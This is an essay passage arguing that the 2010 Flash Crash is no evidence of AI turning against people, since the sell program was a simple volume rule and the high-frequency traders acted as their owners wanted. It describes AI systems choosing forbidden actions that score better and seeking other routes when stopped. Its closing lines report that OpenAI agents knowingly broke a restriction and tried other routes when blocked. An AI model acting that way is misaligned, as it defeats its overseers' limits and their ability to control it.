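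**"The Flash Crash shows that AI will pursue its goals against us."** To do this, a system has to compare possible actions by how well they serve an objective. Its options have to include some that its designers would have forbidden, and it has to choose one of those because it scores better. If people try to stop it, it may look for another way to achieve the objective.

The claim fails because the sell program of 2010 did not have these properties, though many newer systems do. It could only sell futures, at a pace set by the last minute's volume, and it could not rank one method of selling above another. Williams and Yampolskiy's scales put an if-statement at level 0 for autonomy, and conventional software, which they describe as programs that "just run", at level 0 for goals. A volume rule would sit at the bottom of both scales, although Yampolskiy had listed the crash as an AI failure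 five years earlier.

A defender of the claim could point to the sixteen high-frequency traders. Nobody outside their firms knows what software they used, and some of it may have compared possible orders by expected profit. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the sixteen accounts did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These firms profit from speed, and their owners wanted them to take the last good offers before slower traders could on any day. Their behaviour is therefore not evidence of programs turning against the people who run them.

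The conclusion could still be true, but it needs other evidence. OpenAI's agents are a much better case because their instructions included a restriction, they often wrote that they were breaking it, and they tried other routes when one was blocked.
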